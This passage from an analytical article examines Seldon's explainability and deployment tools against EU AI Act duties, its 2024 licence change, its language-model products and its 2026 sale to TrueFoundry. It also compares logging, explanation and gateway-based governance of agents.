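*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, treats that missing record as a legal problem. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk decisions, because many serious failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. The safety argument is persuasive, but the legal one is less certain. Article 12 expressly requires a record of who checked the results only for certain biometric systems, which suggests that legislators deliberately did not require one for lending. A cautious bank would keep the record anyway, since it also has to show that its human oversight works.

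The deployer's duties under Article 26 depend mostly on staff. The bank must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, which no logging product can provide. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer that uses a high-risk system at work must also tell the affected workers and their representatives about it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that many deployers assume these duties are the vendor's job. The article draws on one adviser's work with such companies and gives no count. Still, the mistake is easy to make after reading on Seldon's webinar page that a platform "enables compliance at scale".

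Article 27 is furthest from what Seldon sold. Before a bank first uses a credit-scoring system, it must assess whom the system could harm, how, and what the bank will do if that happens. Prediction logs can help the bank decide, for example, whether to set a lower approval threshold for younger applicants, but they cannot settle the question. Under a 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for these assessments, including through an automated tool. This would make the paperwork easier, but the bank would still have to supply the answers.

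Article 86 gives a refused applicant a right to an explanation, which Saucedo's case for regulation had implied but never stated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An anchor explanation could show why the model refused the application, but not whether an underwriter looked at the case or simply accepted the score. The bank has to add that information and put the anchor into words the applicant can follow.

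How useful the explanation must be is open to dispute. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Act's article on the right does not mention challenging decisions, but the preamble supports BEUC's view by stating that an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. On that reading, a list of the features that influenced a score might not be enough.

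The post and the webinar descriptions leave out a duty that the Act places on suppliers such as Seldon. Under Article 25, a company that supplies tools for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. Newer versions of Seldon Core probably lost that exemption when the licence changed in 2024.

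### Fines and deadlines

In its post, Seldon warned of fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover for using a banned practice, the figures in the Commission's proposal. The final Act raised the maximum to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover (*Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *The EU AI Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two amounts. A lender with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million for a banned practice and up to €60 million for failing to keep logs of its loan model.

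The smaller figure is the relevant one for Seldon's customers, because logging cannot make a banned practice lawful. Article 99, which sets the fines, applies that figure to the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not to those under Articles 27 and 86. For a bank under national supervision, the penalty for refusing to explain a decision therefore depends on national law.

The deadlines have also moved. When Lowdon gave his webinars, the duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for those uses to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. When Seldon changed hands in June 2026,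 none of its customers had had to comply with the requirements it had been citing since 2021.

Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards are meant to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a company can test. Without them, Seldon could say that its platform supported compliance, but neither Seldon nor its customers could check that claim against an agreed measure.

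The postponement covers Articles 9 to 15, 26 and 27. It does not mention Articles 72 and 86, which are in a different chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both articles depend on a system being classed as high-risk, and the rules that determine this for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027. A borrower who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today would therefore have an uncertain case. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72 is not due until September 2027.

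The same borrower might have no case later. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the bank puts its loan model into service in November 2027 and does not change the design, the model could stay outside the rules indefinitely. It is debatable whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change. To claim the exemption, the bank would need to show what it had changed and when, and the version history that Seldon advertised as a help with compliance would be good evidence.

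## Paid licences, language models and the sale of the business, 2024 to 2026

Until January 2024, a bank could use Seldon's free software to serve, monitor and explain its loan model in production, and paid only for extras such as audit logs. On 22 January, Seldon (2024) announced that all future releases of Seldon Core, Alibi Explain and Alibi Detect would move from Apache 2.0 to the Business Source License. Under this licence, the source code is public but production use is restricted until a set date, when the code becomes open source.

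### What stayed free

Anyone may still read, copy and modify the new versions, and use them for development and testing, without paying. Production use requires a commercial licence, for Alibi as well as Seldon Core. Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* define production as any use of a model outside a pre-production environment. A bank therefore has to pay to run a new version of Alibi on its live loan model, even if it serves that model with another company's software.

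Only non-profit educational institutions may use the tools in production for free, as long as they don't sell them or build them into something they sell. Other non-profits, such as consumer charities, would have to pay.

Each version becomes open source under Apache 2.0 four years after its release, so a version from September 2025 stays restricted until September 2029. None will become open source before 22 January 2028, about seven weeks after the AI Act's main duties for credit scoring are due to apply. A lender preparing for those duties can pay for a recent version or use an old one and maintain it without Seldon's help.

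The old versions kept their Apache licence, which does not expire. According to the FAQs, the first releases under the new terms were Core 1.18, Core 2.7, Alibi Explain 0.9.5 and Alibi Detect 0.11.5. The FAQs also include a question about how the change affects users of earlier versions, but Seldon left a paragraph of placeholder Latin in place of the answer.

### Why Seldon changed the licence

Seldon said customers had deployed more than 10 million models, the vast majority with the free Core software. It considered the value of Core and Alibi "no longer commensurate with the licensing and pricing model". It also wanted more control over how others made money from its code.

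In the year to March 2025, the first full financial year under the new licence, Seldon's turnover rose by 16% to £1.87 million, according to Endole's company data page, *Seldon Technologies Limited*. Cash fell by £3.44 million to £1.58 million, and the number of employees fell from 54 to 31. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted less than six months, although the company issued new shares in April and September 2025. Endole does not separate licence sales from other income, so the rise in turnover may have had a cause other than the new licence.

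Seldon called the change a "re-commitment to our open core principles". It stopped describing Core and Alibi as open source but adopted the label "Free & Open", which is misleading because most businesses must pay to use the software in production. The licence text, on Seldon's *License* page, states that it "is not an Open Source license".

Saucedo had praised open source as a way for the industry to police itself, and some of that benefit survived. Regulators can still read the code that produced a bank's explanation, and researchers can still test it on a trial model. But by Saucedo's reasoning about companies and short-run profit, charging for explanation and monitoring tools makes small lenders more likely to go without them. The only product Seldon left under Apache 2.0 was MLServer, a basic program for running models.

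Charging for licences did limited damage, because a large bank can afford one and a small bank can use an older version or another library. Keeping everything free might also have left Seldon unable to pay anyone to maintain the software. The people Saucedo wanted to protect would never have run Alibi themselves, and they depend on their bank to use a tool like it.

### Language models

Seldon launched its LLM Module, a paid add-on for large language models, in the first half of 2024. Customers could use it to run a language model on their own machines or send requests to OpenAI, and to store the history of each conversation. Seldon wrote mostly about speed and hardware efficiency in the launch post, and promised the access management, logging and monitoring it already offered for other models. The post describes no method for explaining a language model's output.

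The post also recommends that human resources departments use language models to sift CVs and "identify the best candidates". It does not mention the AI Act, which classes hiring as high-risk, or bias, which Saucedo had illustrated with Amazon's recruitment tool.

Seldon's *The Practical Guide to Deploying Large Language Models*, undated but from the time of Llama 2 and Claude 2, covers at length how to fit these models onto expensive hardware. A model with a trillion weights needs at least two terabytes of graphics-chip memory at two bytes per weight. Storing each weight in one byte would halve that, though the customer should then test whether the answers have got worse. The server also holds intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. At the guide's figure of one megabyte per token, a 100,000-token prompt needs another 100 gigabytes.

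Scheduling is the other main difficulty. If a server processes requests in fixed batches, a customer who asked for one line has to wait for the longest answer in the batch. The guide recommends continuous batching, in which the server releases finished answers and admits new requests after every token. These techniques support operational reliability, meaning that a deployed model keeps responding with the expected speed and accuracy.

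The guide's passage on monitoring advises customers to log requests and responses to check for harmful outputs, watch for drift and unusual inputs, and trace how a prompt changes as it passes through a chain of agents. Agents are language models that can take actions such as searching a database or sending an email. The passage says Seldon Core 2 has "explainability features" but does not describe how they would apply to generated text. The module's product page, Seldon's *From Dream to Deployed+*, was equally brief in October 2025, listing explainability among the available "integrations".

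A trace differs from an explanation. Suppose the invented bank uses a language model to summarise each loan application for the underwriter. A trace could show the application, the instructions and the finished summary. If the summary emphasises two missed payments and omits a recent pay rise, the underwriter can find the omission by comparing the texts, but the trace does not show why the model left the pay rise out.

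The guide comes closer to explanation when it discusses retrieval, in which the software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model may then cite the passages it used, which the guide says adds some trust and counters the risk of invented answers. A reader can check the answer against a cited passage, but the model also generates the citation, and its answer may have depended on something other than that passage.

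Alibi's methods could help in a narrower case, such as if the bank used a language model to sort emails into "complaint" and "other". An anchor search could replace words in an email, query the model again, and find which words were enough to keep the label the same. But the search needs a label to compare, and a drafted letter doesn't have one. The search also needs many queries, and a thousand at two seconds each would take more than half an hour if the model handled them one at a time.

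Seldon's own description of the paid Alibi Explain module is consistent with this limit. The company's *Explainability+* page advertises explanations for classification and regression models, which return a label or a number. For language models, Seldon mainly sold deployment, logging, performance monitoring and ways to cut costs. By May 2026, it also advertised "built-in and enabled guardrails" to restrict what these models may receive or produce.

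### Governance in the late product pages

Seldon advertises *Explainability+* as a way for data scientists and other practitioners to "debug, trust, and govern" their models with "auditable explainers". The explainers are auditable to some extent, because a customer can save one with its reference data, settings and model files, and load it again elsewhere. This could prevent mismatched anchors like those in Saucedo's loan notebook if the settings included the random seed, but the page does not mention the seed. It also does not mention giving explanations to the people affected by a model's decisions.

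The main remaining mention of ethics was on the download page for Seldon's language-model guide, *The Guide to Deploying LLMs for Real-World Deployments*. There, Seldon promised readers they would learn "ethical AI practices for transparency and bias mitigation" and get advice on architecture, cost, maintenance and testing.

Seldon reserved most of its governance features for Seldon Enterprise Platform, which it described in its licence overview as including "auditing, governance and risk management, plus compliance controls". Yet in December 2025 the product menu on Seldon's *Guides* page omitted the Enterprise Platform and listed Core, Core+, MLServer and separate modules for language models, explanation, detection and performance metrics. Seldon may still have been selling the platform, but a visitor looking for governance software would have seen the explanation and monitoring modules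 first.

### The sale to TrueFoundry

On 24 June 2026, TrueFoundry, a San Francisco company that sells software for running and controlling AI systems, announced that it had acquired "Seldon AI". The announcement used this trading name and did not identify the legal company. SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) described the deal as a purchase of Seldon Technologies Ltd. for an undisclosed price. A month later, TrueFoundry's chief executive, Nikunj Bajaj, wrote in *TrueFoundry + Seldon* (2026) that the company had acquired "Seldon's business and customers".

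These could be different transactions. A buyer of the company would own its shares, and the company would keep its contracts, debts and employees. A buyer of the business could take the customer contracts and software and leave the company itself with its existing shareholders. Bajaj's wording suggests a sale of the business, and Bajaj was in a position to know, but a blog post for customers is weak evidence of a deal's legal form.

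No published source establishes what became of Seldon Technologies Limited. Endole listed it as active in October 2025, eight months before the sale. Seldon's licence page still named it as the licensor of Seldon Core on 2 December 2026, but this is consistent with either kind of deal, and the page may have been out of date. The company's accounts for the year to March 2026 are due by 31 December and may explain what happened.

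The press release quotes Mark Stripp, a Seldon vice-president, welcoming the deal. Neither TrueFoundry nor SiliconANGLE has reported how many employees moved to the new owner, or whether they included any researchers who had worked on Alibi.

Bajaj told customers that their models would keep running on TrueFoundry's AI Deploy platform and that they would get support while they adopted it. TrueFoundry (2026) said in a technical post on the day of the announcement that Core 2 pipelines, which link several models into one application, would translate to its own system without a rewrite. Neither Bajaj's post nor TrueFoundry's covers moving old prediction records and audit logs. The invented bank would need these if an applicant asked after the move why an earlier version of the loan model had rejected their application.

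### The Alibi libraries after the sale

In its technical post, TrueFoundry lists Alibi Detect and Alibi Explain among the things Seldon brings, and says "risk and clinical teams" rely on them. It adds that drift detection and model explanations will feed into its platform. The press release and Bajaj's later post don't mention Alibi, and TrueFoundry has not announced who will maintain the libraries or whether it will change their licence.

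The latest available repository data also predates the sale. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the last code updates as 4 September 2025 for *alibi* and 3 September 2025 for *alibi-detect*. Neither repository had been archived, which would usually mean work had stopped. But the index last checked them on 5 September 2025, so it doesn't show whether development continued after that.

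TrueFoundry described predictive machine learning as "mostly built" and said new spending was going to language models and agents. Alibi was designed for predictive models, so it may get little investment. If TrueFoundry abandoned the libraries, other developers could still build on the old Apache versions immediately, and on each later version once its four-year restriction ended, which the licence guarantees for every version already released.

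### Two meanings of governance

Seldon described its Enterprise Platform as providing "oversight and governance" for machine learning deployments. In practice, this mostly meant setting rules for who could deploy a model and recording its versions and predictions. TrueFoundry uses "governance" to cover a wider range of software. Its AI Gateway gives customers access to more than 1,000 language models through one connection, with access controls, guardrails and a log of each request. Its Agent Gateway extends these controls to the tools that agents use and the tasks they pass to one another. If a request goes through a fraud model, a language model and an agent, TrueFoundry promises to log and govern every step in the same way.

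Seldon's detectors worked on copies of requests, so a warning could arrive after the bank had sent its refusal. TrueFoundry's gateway sits in the path of the request, so it can stop a call before it happens, though it adds about three or four milliseconds. The bank could let an agent read an applicant's file but block it from sending a refusal letter until an underwriter had approved the letter.

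That is a stronger form of control than Seldon's deployment records provided, and agents make it more necessary because they can act as well as predict. But it does not require anyone to understand the decision. The gateway could hold the letter until the underwriter approved it, and log the approval, without giving the underwriter or the applicant a reason for the refusal. TrueFoundry treats explanations as a signal of model quality, and none of its three announcements mentions bias or the AI Act.
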